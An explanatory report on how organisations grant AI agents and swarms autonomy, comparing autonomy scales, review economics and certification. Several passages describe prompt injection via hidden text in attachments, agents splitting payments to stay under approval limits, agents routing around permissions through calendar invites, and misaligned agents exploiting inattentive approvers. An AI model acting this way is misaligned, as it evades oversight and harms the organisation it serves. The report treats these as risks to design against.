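# From AI copilots to supervised agents and swarms in armed forces and companies

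## From AI assistants to agents and swarms: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions towards a goal, such as sending a message, changing a file or steering a vehicle. Most people first met the current generation of AI as a chatbot or "copilot", which suggests or drafts while a person decides and carries out every action. Companies and armed forces are now moving from copilots to agents that work under supervision, and in some places to groups of agents or drones that one person oversees. A person using a copilot exercises judgment before anything happens, but a person supervising agents may do so while an action is under way, afterwards or not at all.

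### How an agent is built, and why acting differs from advising

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that has learned from vast quantities of text and writes new text in reply to what it reads. On its own, the model can only write, so developers add "scaffolding", ordinary software that lets it operate tools. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered about 140 experts in January 2025 to identify these tools, and its *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* sorts them into three groups by purpose. Tools for perception include internet search and company databases. Tools for reasoning include a planner that splits a job into smaller tasks, a calculator and a memory. Tools for action let the model log in to an account, run code, make a phone call, move a robotic arm or hand work to another agent.

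These parts run in a loop. Suppose a manager asks an agent to chase customers who have not paid. The model writes a short plan, then a call to a tool, such as a search of the accounts database. The scaffolding runs the search and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. The cycle repeats until the model judges that it has reached the goal, it hits a limit, or a person stops it. Memory carries notes from one round to the next and sometimes from one job to another, and it can carry mistakes too. In a March 2026 letter to NIST, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, warned that an agent may save a mistaken inference and treat it as settled from then on.

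A person can ignore a copilot's bad suggestion, but an agent's bad action has already happened by the time anyone judges it. Anthropic gives the example of a user who tells an agent to delete last month's emails and the emails from a certain person, meaning only the emails that person sent last month. The agent deletes all of last month's emails and everything the person ever sent. A copilot that misread the request in the same way would have listed too many emails, and the user could have noticed before deleting any. The agent had permission to delete mail and followed the request as it read it, without any attack or malfunction. Attackers can make matters worse by planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads during its work, causing it to take a bad action where a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

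The difference between an assistant and an agent is one of degree, however. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they can't recall a payment so easily. NIST's experts therefore proposed sorting tools by whether they can only read or can also change things, and by whether their effects can be reversed. An agent that can only read a database is still close to being an adviser. Advice can also do harm when people follow it without enough checking, a tendency researchers call automation bias. A clerk who approves every draft payment without reading it has left most of the decision to the software, even if it is called an assistant.

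### Capability, agency and autonomy

Discussions of agents often confuse capability, agency and autonomy. Capability is what a system is technically able to do. The clearest definitions of agency and autonomy come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, with "intention" used loosely enough to include machines. In practice, an agent's agency depends on the range of actions its tools allow. Autonomy is the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement.

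An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run in the background of an application all day, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised. It has high autonomy but low agency. An agent that has a web browser, access to files and the power to run code, but asks its user before every step, has far more agency and far less autonomy. An organisation can therefore limit the harm an agent can do in two separate ways, by taking away tools or by requiring it to ask before it acts.

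Feng and colleagues therefore argue that autonomy is a design decision and need not rise just because models improve. They imagine one agent, with a fixed model, a fixed set of tools and an ordinary computer, that is asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest of their five levels, for which they think the word "copilot" is apt, the user plans the research and opens the browser, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At a higher level, the same agent draws up the research plan, does the reading and consults the user on which areas to explore. Its allowed autonomy, meaning what it may do without a person, has changed, but its capability has not. Conversely, a rather limited agent can safely work alone on a simple, well-bounded job.

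The separation is less clear in practice, because a capable agent finds ways to act that nobody listed. Anthropic describes an agent without email access that discovers it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In another of its examples, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. In both cases someone had set the permissions but misjudged the agency that came with them, so an organisation should probably review what it allows whenever it installs a stronger model, even if the list of permissions stays the same.

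Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent", a term that computer scientists have used in different senses since the 1970s. They quote OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and also give an Anthropic definition based on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. A well-equipped agent that asks before every step fits Anthropic's definition better, because OpenAI's requires independence. Lassiter and Bent also cite research in which people hesitated to give an agent any instruction because they could not tell how far it would go. For most purposes, the safest definition is a broad one that leaves open how freely the agent may act: an AI model joined to tools, memory and a planning loop so that it can take actions towards a goal.

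### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe how free a system is to act without a person. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens. The agent that chases unpaid bills drafts each reminder and waits for approval. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts unless a person watching it steps in. The agent sends the reminders while a supervisor follows them on a screen and can stop the run. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time, although someone may read the records later. Military writers apply the same terms to weapons, where the action is usually an attack on a target.

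Whether a human is in, on or out of the loop depends on the action, so it can vary within a single system. An agent might search freely, send routine mail under observation and need a signature before it moves money. It also depends on whether the human has time to intervene. A supervisor who has two seconds to stop something that takes ten seconds to understand is in practice out of the loop, even if the organisation records them as on it.

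Anthropic argues that if a person must approve every action an agent takes, much of the gain in efficiency disappears and the person might as well do the task directly. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in that conclusion, but it is hard to dispute where checking a step takes as long as doing it. The company would have people set the direction, review the results and step in when something goes wrong. That division of labour is sensible if people can notice the few actions that have gone wrong among a great many.

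None of the three positions makes the machine responsible. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, a commentary for the defence site War on the Rocks, Nichols (2026) argues enthusiastically that the US military should treat agents as subordinates under a human commander. But Nichols notes that the comparison with soldiers fails because an agent, unlike a person ordered into a post, does not become answerable for the post, so the commander has to own every authority and every risk.

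### Two meanings of "swarm"

People call several agents working together a swarm, but the word means different things in software and in military writing. In software, a swarm is a group of programs. *From Copilots to Swarms*, a promotional article by the software firm Baytech Consulting that is useful mainly as evidence of how the industry uses the term, describes an "agentic swarm" that takes an engineer's request, studies the existing code, writes the new part, tests it and submits it for review while the engineer does something else. In military writing, a swarm is a group of vehicles, most often drones. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, defines swarming as the structured and coordinated collaboration of several capabilities of the same type. The two fields' terms now overlap, as the army article has "multi-agent teams"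 in its title and the software article has "swarms". "Agent team" is a clearer name for several software agents that divide a task and pass work to one another, and "drone swarm" is clearer for several uncrewed vehicles that coordinate among themselves and take commands as a group.

The two share some supervision problems. One person supervises many machines and cannot follow them all. An error in one member can spread to the rest, and the group may do something that nobody would predict from watching any single member. An order to stop has to reach every member.

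In other respects, teams of software agents and drone swarms differ. An operator can suspend a software agent between two steps, inspect it and restart it from a saved copy. A drone in flight has a draining battery and a radio link that an enemy may jam, and stopping it means landing it, bringing it home or letting it fall. The law of armed conflict governs attacks by armed drones, while a company's agents come under the ordinary rules on contracts, personal data and liability. A team of coding agents can do serious and expensive damage, but much of it can be repaired, whereas an armed swarm can kill the wrong people. Good results with agent teams are therefore weak evidence that drone swarms are safe to field, and good results with drone swarms are also weak evidence that agent teams are safe to use.

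### A path from copilot to governed swarm

One proposed path for adopting these systems has four stages. An organisation begins with copilots, then moves to governed agents, each of which has a named owner, limited permissions, recorded actions and a way for someone to stop it. The third stage is supervised autonomy, in which the system acts without approval for each step while a person watches and can intervene. The fourth is the governed swarm, an agent team or drone swarm with limits, records and a stop that apply to the whole group as well as to each member.

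The path is partly a description of what organisations are doing and partly a recommendation that they put controls in place before giving AI more freedom. *Safe deployment and governance*, a white paper from the company TCEL, makes a version of this recommendation, arguing that an agent should earn its autonomy in stages. Those stages would start earlier than this path does, with a "shadow" mode in which the agent's output is used only for comparison.

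Organisations need not move through these stages in order. In software work, according to the engineer Addy Osmani in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, it is normal to switch between suggestion, supervised action and the direction of several agents a few times during one task. Osmani would keep to suggestions where mistakes would have serious consequences. Feng and colleagues also think the copilot level suits high-stakes expert work and people who are still learning a skill. Some organisations will have good reasons to keep certain jobs at the first stage indefinitely. Others never went through it. Warships carried guns that could fire automatically on incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision decades before office workers had copilots.

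### Where things stand in late 2026

Agents can now complete long pieces of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2023 that length was about four minutes. By August 2026, Nichols reports, it had passed 16 hours, the limit of what METR can reliably measure. But the results are uneven. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six tries and failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had managed. A 50% success rate is useful for tracking progress, but hardly anyone would leave an agent unsupervised on important work at that rate.

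AI use by companies is growing from a fairly low base. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), citing Goldman Sachs's December reading of a Census Bureau survey, reports that 25.0% of US workplaces use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it. In the same survey, overall use had stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Much of this use is narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an economics paper based on a supplement to the survey, found that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

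Those figures cover AI of every kind. The best recent source on agents is a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which questioned 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenues of $1 billion or more said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Of all respondents, 47% said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, against about two in ten for agents. The sample leans heavily towards large companies, and nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use of AI, so these percentages do not represent business as a whole.

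The US military has given a larger share of its people access to AI. In September 2026 a senior Pentagon official said that 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's portal to commercial models, and that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The figure at the start of the second Trump administration was roughly 80,000. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day after Harper's article, gives a higher number, which is hard to reconcile with 1.7 million unless the two counts cover different dates or different people. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, also claims that its personnel deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in the portal's first six months. That total includes whatever users chose to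 build, so an agent that summarises documents for one officer counts as much as an agent with permission to change records.

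## How the stages of autonomy are defined

Engineers have numbered degrees of autonomy since the 1970s. Most of their scales run from a person doing nearly everything to a machine doing nearly everything, but they measure different things. Some measure who makes a single decision, and others measure the user's part in a whole task, the rights that software holds, or the authority an organisation is willing to give it. The same agent can therefore be halfway up one scale and near the top of another.

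### Ten levels for a single decision

The best-known scale comes from work on underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They set out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
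2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and then reports what it did.
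8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and determines whether the person should hear about it.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

A human is in the loop at level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of it from level 7 upwards. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. Most later scales drop this distinction, but it still matters in an office, where a manager who reads only the summary an agent chose to write is close to level 9. The Pentagon's categories for weapons also depend on who decides, but only for one decision, the choice of target.

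The scale leaves out how much harm a decision could do, how long the machine works alone and how many machines the person is watching. This makes it awkward to apply to a modern agent, which may make several hundred decisions in an afternoon, some trivial and some serious, at different levels of autonomy.

### The user's part in a whole task

Feng and colleagues classify autonomy task by task, using five levels named after the user's role. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who divides the plan with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any moment, so the developer has to build a shared view of progress and a way to hand work back and forth. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*, who can comment, pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take over. At level 4 the user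 is an *approver*, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch.

The user acts as a consultant to a level 3 agent and as an approver for a level 4 agent. In one example, an agent has to write up its research on generative AI. At level 3, it may ask what kind of report the user wants. At level 4, it chooses a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm.

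Approval therefore comes halfway up Sheridan and Verplank's scale but near the top of this one. Sheridan and Verplank's operator approves whatever decision is at hand, while Feng and colleagues' approver sees only the few decisions that the agent passes on during a long task it otherwise does alone. Feng and colleagues worry that such users will lose interest and approve everything, and that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could exploit this to get risky actions through.

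Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks without help, then adding user involvement in each round until it reaches a required pass rate. An agent that passes alone is at level 5. But this test partly measures competence, which they want to keep separate from autonomy. An agent built to run without help would be placed at a lower level if it kept failing, even though nobody had restricted it.

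*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages for companies. *Assisted agents* give recommendations, while people keep the authority to decide. *Collaborative agents* plan and carry out work with people. Under *supervised autonomy*, agents do restricted tasks by themselves, subject to human review and rules about when to call a person. Under *governed autonomy*, agents have more freedom within company policies and leave records that someone can audit.

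Cheng and colleagues would let a system move to the next stage only after it has proved reliable. They would also require full records, clear responsibility and human oversight at every stage, even as people take part in fewer steps. Their only worked example, an agent that answers customers' emails, is an illustration rather than a real deployment, so it provides no evidence that companies following these stages have fewer accidents.

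### The rights software uses without a person

The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) defines six levels: prompt and response, retrieval, tool use, single agent, multi-agent system and swarm. The levels differ mainly in the rights that the system exercises with no human involved at the moment of action. At every level it can read data and draw inferences. From level 3 it can also use tools, from level 4 it can take actions that change something, and from level 5 it can delegate work to other agents. Retrieval (level 2) adds no new right but changes where the system gets its information. Swarm (level 6) adds none either, but the person now oversees a whole fleet with a kill switch.

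Tool rights and action rights are easy to confuse. A tool right covers which tools an agent may use and with what settings. An action right covers what kinds of effects the agent may cause, up to what value, and whether anyone can reverse them. For example, an agent might be allowed to open the payment system but not to pay out more than $500. Rights are easier to audit than roles because an auditor can look them up in the system's settings, while a role such as "collaborator" describes a relationship that somebody has to observe.

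Of these scales, only this one has separate levels for groups of agents. But it treats having more agents as having more autonomy, so a team of agents that only gives advice does not fit well at any level.

### Why ExxonMobil's researchers use two scales

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a team at ExxonMobil and proposes two scales, one for what the company permits the system to do and one for what the system can do.

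| Level | Allowed autonomy (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hands on": a person calls the system for one small task at a time | Recognises patterns or returns a result when called |
| 2 | "Instructions on": the system advises and people carry out every action | Reasons well enough to help with decisions, as in forecasting |
| 3 | "Eyes on": the system carries out a workflow under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that a person has defined, like a junior operator |
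| 4 | "Mind on": people set goals and limits but do not supervise the steps | Works out its own route to a goal, like a senior operator |
| 5 | "Mind off": people set policies and delegate the authority to act | Runs and adapts a whole operation, like a plant manager |

A system's capability limits the level it can be given, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. Within that limit, the company chooses a level according to the risk. Zheng and colleagues compare this to management, in which an employee may be able to do a job and still need approval. They also want definitions that stay valid when the technology changes. Keeping the two scales separate lets a company raise or lower a system's permission without reassessing its capability. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

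Their first deployed system repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. One agent takes requests and directs specialist agents that find gaps, read logs and start repair jobs. Each specialist is at C3, but the team is at C4 because it can turn a request to find and fix gaps into a plan and carry it out. The company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other systems that depend on the data.

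The other system, which also consists of several agents, helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas wells. It could work at A3, but the company holds it at A2, where it only advises. There is no independent record to check its conclusions against, and nobody can undo a bad choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. The two cases show that a large company can work with separate scales, but not that the scales make it safer, because Zheng and colleagues give no accident or error rates for either system.

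The ceiling that capability places on autonomy is open to question. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent is highly autonomous, but under ExxonMobil's scheme a program that can only return results when called is at C1 and may never go above A1. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope, which is hard to reconcile with their table. A ceiling is sensible for open-ended work but too strict for simple jobs like that of a thermostat, which runs unsupervised even though it can hardly plan.

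### Matching the scales

Vendors also define stages. Microsoft's *2025* (2025), an annual report on office work from a company that sells both copilots and agents, describes three phases. AI begins as an assistant, then joins teams as a "digital colleague" that takes on particular tasks, and finally runs whole business processes while people set the direction and check in as needed. These phases describe how a company adopts AI, but include no test of whether a given system is ready for the next one.

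Microsoft's *Agents, human agency, and the opportunity for every organization* (2026) instead described four modes of working with AI: delegation, collaboration, asking and exploration. It also reported that the number of active agents in the company's office software had grown 15-fold in a year. An agent counts as active if a user starts it at least once in a four-week period, so the figure doesn't measure how freely agents act.

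The scales fit the path from copilot to governed swarm only roughly:

| | Copilot | Governed agent | Supervised autonomy | Governed swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Levels 2–4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | No level for groups; many single steps at 7 or above |
| Feng and colleagues | Operator | Collaborator, consultant or approver | Approver, for exceptions only | Approver or observer |
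| Cheng and colleagues | Assisted agents | Collaborative agents | Supervised autonomy | Governed autonomy |
| Darapaneni and colleagues | Prompt and response; retrieval | Tool use | Single agent | Multi-agent system; swarm |
| Zheng and colleagues | A1–A2 | A3, with approval | A3, with a way to reverse or contain actions | A3 or A4, whatever the number of agents |
| Microsoft | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 2 or 3 | Phase 3 |
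| Human's role | Decides and carries out every action | Approves consequential actions beforehand | Watches, intervenes and handles exceptions | Sets goals and limits for the group and handles exceptions |
| Typical failure | The person accepts a bad draft | The person approves requests without reading them | A wrong action takes effect before anyone notices | An error passes between members, or the group exceeds a limit that each member respects |
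| Minimum conditions | No power to act; sources at hand for checking | Named owner, limited permissions, approval thresholds, records and a stop | All of these, plus rules for calling a person, time to intervene and a way to reverse or contain actions | All of these, plus limits on the group's total, a record of every handoff and one stop for all members |

A3 appears under three of the four stages, so a company that has put a system at A3 still has to decide whether a person approves each action beforehand or can only reverse it afterward.

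### One invoice at four stages

Suppose a manufacturer orders and receives 1,000 boxes at $4 each, but the supplier bills it for 1,200. The manufacturer owes $4,000, and the invoice is for $4,800.

A copilot reads the invoice and drafts a payment of $4,800. A clerk compares the draft with the order and the delivery note, corrects the amount and makes the payment on the bank's website. The copilot can read documents but has no access to the bank. The main danger is that the clerk, having found the last fifty drafts correct, copies the figure without checking it.

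A governed agent compares the three documents itself, prepares a payment of $4,000 and asks the clerk to release it. The finance manager is the agent's named owner, the agent can pay only suppliers on an approved list, and a log records each step. The clerk now has to judge the agent's reasoning as well as the amount, so the request should show all three documents together. If the clerk gets 200 requests a day, each with little more than an "approve" button, the approvals will soon provide very little oversight.

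Under supervised autonomy, the agent pays any invoice below $1,000 that matches the order and the delivery note, as long as the supplier's bank details have not changed. The invoice for the boxes does not meet these conditions, so it goes to the clerk, who also watches the smaller payments on a screen and can stop them. A typical mistake at this stage is paying an invoice twice because the supplier sent it by both email and post.

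Payments do not fit this stage easily. Darapaneni and colleagues class a payment as irreversible, because even money that is later recovered has still reached the wrong person, and they would have a person review it first. One compromise is to hold the agent's payments in a queue until five o'clock, which gives the clerk some hours to cancel them before any money leaves.

At the last stage, a team of four agents does the work. One reads invoices, one checks them, one pays, and one writes to suppliers to dispute charges, in this case to ask for a corrected invoice. Staff set the limits and handle disputes that the agents cannot settle. Darapaneni and colleagues show how such a team can fail, using the example of a state revenue office with three agents. A citizen's complaint arrives with hidden text in an attachment, ordering a refund of 5,000 rupees. Although each agent works as designed,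 the first includes the order in its summary, the second treats the summary as part of the file and requests the refund, and the third has the tool to pay it. In the same way, a box supplier could hide a line in an invoice saying that the buyer had agreed to take 1,200 boxes.

They also describe two purchasing agents that learn to split a budget so that neither reaches the amount that requires approval. The invoice team could pay the $4,800 in five parts of $960, each below the $1,000 limit. The limit therefore has to apply to the team's total payments to a supplier. An agent that delegates work should pass on only permissions it holds, and a single command has to stop all four agents.

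### Whether the path is a ladder

The US Defense Science Board, a military advisory panel, has rejected the idea that systems progress from one level of autonomy to the next and that higher is better, as the word "stage" suggests. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a board task force that had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies on "levels of autonomy" called them "counter-productive" because they concentrate on the computer at the expense of its collaboration with the operator. It also objected that they wrongly imply a vehicle can run at one level for an entire mission. The task force wanted designers to divide each function between person and machine, and to vary that division with the phase of the mission and the level of command.

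The task force thought the Pentagon was making too little use of proven autonomous functions, such as automatic landing and automatic return to base after a lost radio link. A drone might do both without help while people interpret all its pictures, and a single autonomy level for the whole drone would hide that division of work.

The invoice system also mixes levels of autonomy. It is nominally under supervised autonomy, but it reads invoices unsupervised, pays small ones under supervision, needs approval to pay large ones and cannot change a supplier's bank details. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore want organisations to choose a level for each class of task. Microsoft also expected many organisations to be in all three of its phases at once.

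Not every task should eventually reach the highest level. A better model may fix unreliability, but other reasons for keeping a task at a low level remain however good the software gets. The action may be irreversible, the law may require a person to answer for it, or a trainee may need the practice. Changing a supplier's bank details probably belongs with a person permanently, because it happens rarely, fraudsters often target it, and phoning the supplier to check takes little effort. Such limits apply to individual tasks rather than whole systems. ExxonMobil's researchers think that small, reversible parts of the oilfield work could move up to A3 as automatic checks improve, while the rest stays advisory.

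Feng and colleagues accept that keeping a person involved can also do harm, because a user who cannot follow very complex material may introduce errors the agent would have avoided. They still think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They also point out that adjacent levels can be almost equally dangerous. A level 4 agent that needs only one simple approval to go ahead with a risky plan is hardly safer than a level 5 agent.

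Another defect of the path from copilot to governed swarm is that its last step changes both the number of agents and their freedom. ExxonMobil's oilfield system has several agents with almost no freedom, and a company could give a single agent a great deal of freedom. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions, including learning and goal-directed behaviour, on which systems can be more or less like agents. A system need not advance on all five together.

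The levels are still useful as a shared vocabulary and as a checklist. Zheng and colleagues keep their levels few because lawyers, engineers and risk staff need a few plain terms that they all understand. Each higher level removes a check that a person used to make, so the organisation has to put something in its place first. Before the clerk stops approving small payments, the company needs matching rules, a delay and a way to cancel.

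Work at a lower stage also provides evidence of how the software would perform at the next one. If the clerk corrected 30 of the last 1,000 drafts, the company can estimate that the software would have paid about 3% of those invoices wrongly on its own. The estimate depends on how carefully the clerk checked, since a clerk who accepted every draft unread would have recorded no errors.

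## Deciding when an agent gains or loses authority

Once an organisation has defined its levels of autonomy, it has to assign each system a level and change that level when the evidence changes. ExxonMobil's reviewers start at the highest level the system's capability allows and lower it until they find the risk acceptable.

### The ExxonMobil procedure

Zheng and colleagues built the procedure on a review process that the company had already run for two years, with risk questionnaires, trained advisers and a dashboard of AI projects. It has four steps:

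1. Reviewers assess what the system can do. The result sets the ceiling on its allowed autonomy.
2. They consider how much harm the system could do at that level, whether anyone could reverse it and who would answer for it.
3. If the risk is too high, they go down a level and ask again.
4. If it is still too high at A1, the lowest level, the company does not deploy the system and its developers have to redesign it.

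Whether an agent's actions can be undone depends on its job. A coding agent's edits to a file can be reversed if a version-control system keeps every earlier copy, but commands sent to a chemical plant may have permanent effects. Accountability depends on the agent's level. Nobody watches the steps at A4, so most failures there trace back to the people who wrote the goals and limits. A company should choose A4 only if it is ready to answer for those people's work.

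The company's data-repair system, whose agents find and fix gaps in drilling data, went through this procedure. Its C4 rating allowed A4, but the company ruled that out. An unsupervised repair job can corrupt other systems, waste a great deal of computing power, or introduce errors that nobody notices.

The company accepted A3. Staff can check each repair against an independent record and undo it, and each agent reasons for only three or four steps at a time. A supervisor approves the consequential jobs. The software passes the user's identity to every tool, limits how many times an agent can repeat a loop and keeps a log that nobody can alter. Zheng and colleagues think A2 would also suit this system, with the agents recommending repairs and staff carrying them out. A company could start at A2, get better at undoing repairs, then move up to A3, and return to A2 if conditions got worse.

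The procedure puts its questions in a sensible order, but Zheng and colleagues leave open the hardest one, how much risk is acceptable, and refer readers to whatever risk assessment they already have. Their case for A3 also relies on repairs being reversible, which is hard to reconcile with their warning about unnoticed errors. Staff can undo a bad repair only after they find it, and by then other systems may have used the data. An action should probably count as reversible only if staff can still undo it by the time they would normally notice a mistake.

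### Weighing expected harm against the cost of review

Darapaneni and colleagues treat the placement of human approval as an economic problem and use the expected harm of an autonomous action to price it. A simple version of the calculation needs five quantities:

- *p*, the probability that an action is wrong
- *H*, the average loss from a wrong action, after staff have reversed what they can
- *d*, the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches
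- *c*, the cost of reviewing one action, including delay and any good actions the reviewer blocks by mistake
- *r*, the share of actions that someone reviews

The expected cost of each action is then *rc* + *p*(1 − *rd*)*H*, where the first term is the expected cost of review and the second is the expected harm that review doesn't prevent. Reviewing an action costs *c* and prevents an average loss of *pdH*, so review is worthwhile when *pdH* is greater than *c*.

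Suppose an invoice agent gets 3% of its payments wrong, and each wrong payment loses $200 on average. A clerk spends $2 of working time on each check and catches 80% of the errors. Each check prevents an average loss of 0.03 × 0.8 × $200, or $4.80, so the clerk should keep checking. The break-even error rate is $2 ÷ (0.8 × $200), or 1.25%. Below that, the checks cost more than they save. If a wrong payment would lose $10,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.025%. The same agent might therefore be given supervised autonomy for small payments but need approval for large ones.

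The formula also implies that the cheapest policy for identical actions is to review either all of them or none. A company therefore gains more by sorting actions by value or type, and reviewing all or none of each class, than by checking a random share of everything. A random sample is still useful for measuring *p*.

Several of the model's assumptions are weak. It uses average losses, but a company that can survive a thousand losses of $200 might not survive a single loss of $200,000. The company has no right to trade some harms, such as a death or a breach of the law, against a clerk's time, so it should rule those out first and apply the model to what remains. It may also undercount *H* when the loss falls on a customer or a bystander.

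The calculation also treats errors as independent. A faulty AI model can repeat one mistake in every payment of a certain kind until somebody notices, and an attacker will aim for the payment with the largest loss. The catch rate *d* is not fixed either, because it falls when a reviewer has too much to review. The calculation needs a good estimate of *p*, which is difficult to get when the break-even rate is 1 in 4,000.

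### Who could certify an agent

A company that estimates its own agent's error rate has a reason to prefer a low figure. Feng and colleagues propose an outside check called an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, instructions and tools in one environment. Other developers and other agents could read it before working with the certified agent.

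The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. Feng and colleagues compare such a company to Cloudflare, a web security firm that issues certificates to websites. A developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. Autonomy cases are based on safety cases, in which a developer argues that a system is safe for a particular use. The issuer would run private tests and either grant the certificate or send the case back.

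The certificate would lapse when the agent or its surroundings changed. For example, adding a tool that could alter a database would create new situations in which the agent should ask for approval. The developer would then have to submit an updated agent and case, though the issuer might deal with minor changes quickly.

Frequent renewal could overwhelm an issuer. METR, a nonprofit, needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model and lacks the capacity to cover every release, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Companies would change tools and instructions far more often than developers release models. A for-profit issuer might work faster, but it would take fees from the firms it judges.

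The certificate would limit how independently an agent acts, but it would indicate little about how often the agent is wrong. An agent certified as a collaborator (level 2) could still make frequent mistakes, so a company would need separate evidence of reliability.

### Why a time horizon does not show reliability

The best-known measure of what agents can do is METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results of repeated attempts at tasks drawn mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon does not measure how long the agent can safely run alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

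The length of the tasks that AI models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, has risen very fast. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) put it at about 50 minutes for the best models, doubling every seven months. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

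But an agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, and one time in five on tasks as long as its 80% horizon, which METR also publishes. Results also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing which of these groups a job belongs to would help a manager more than knowing the horizon.

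METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%.

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are also self-contained and software can score them. Agents do worse when people judge the whole result. The November update added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the newest models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

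Tests on companies' own work have given similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success and found that those estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because Naam converted scores from Epoch's index to get the benchmark estimates, but even a much smaller gap would matter to a company deciding how far to trust an agent.

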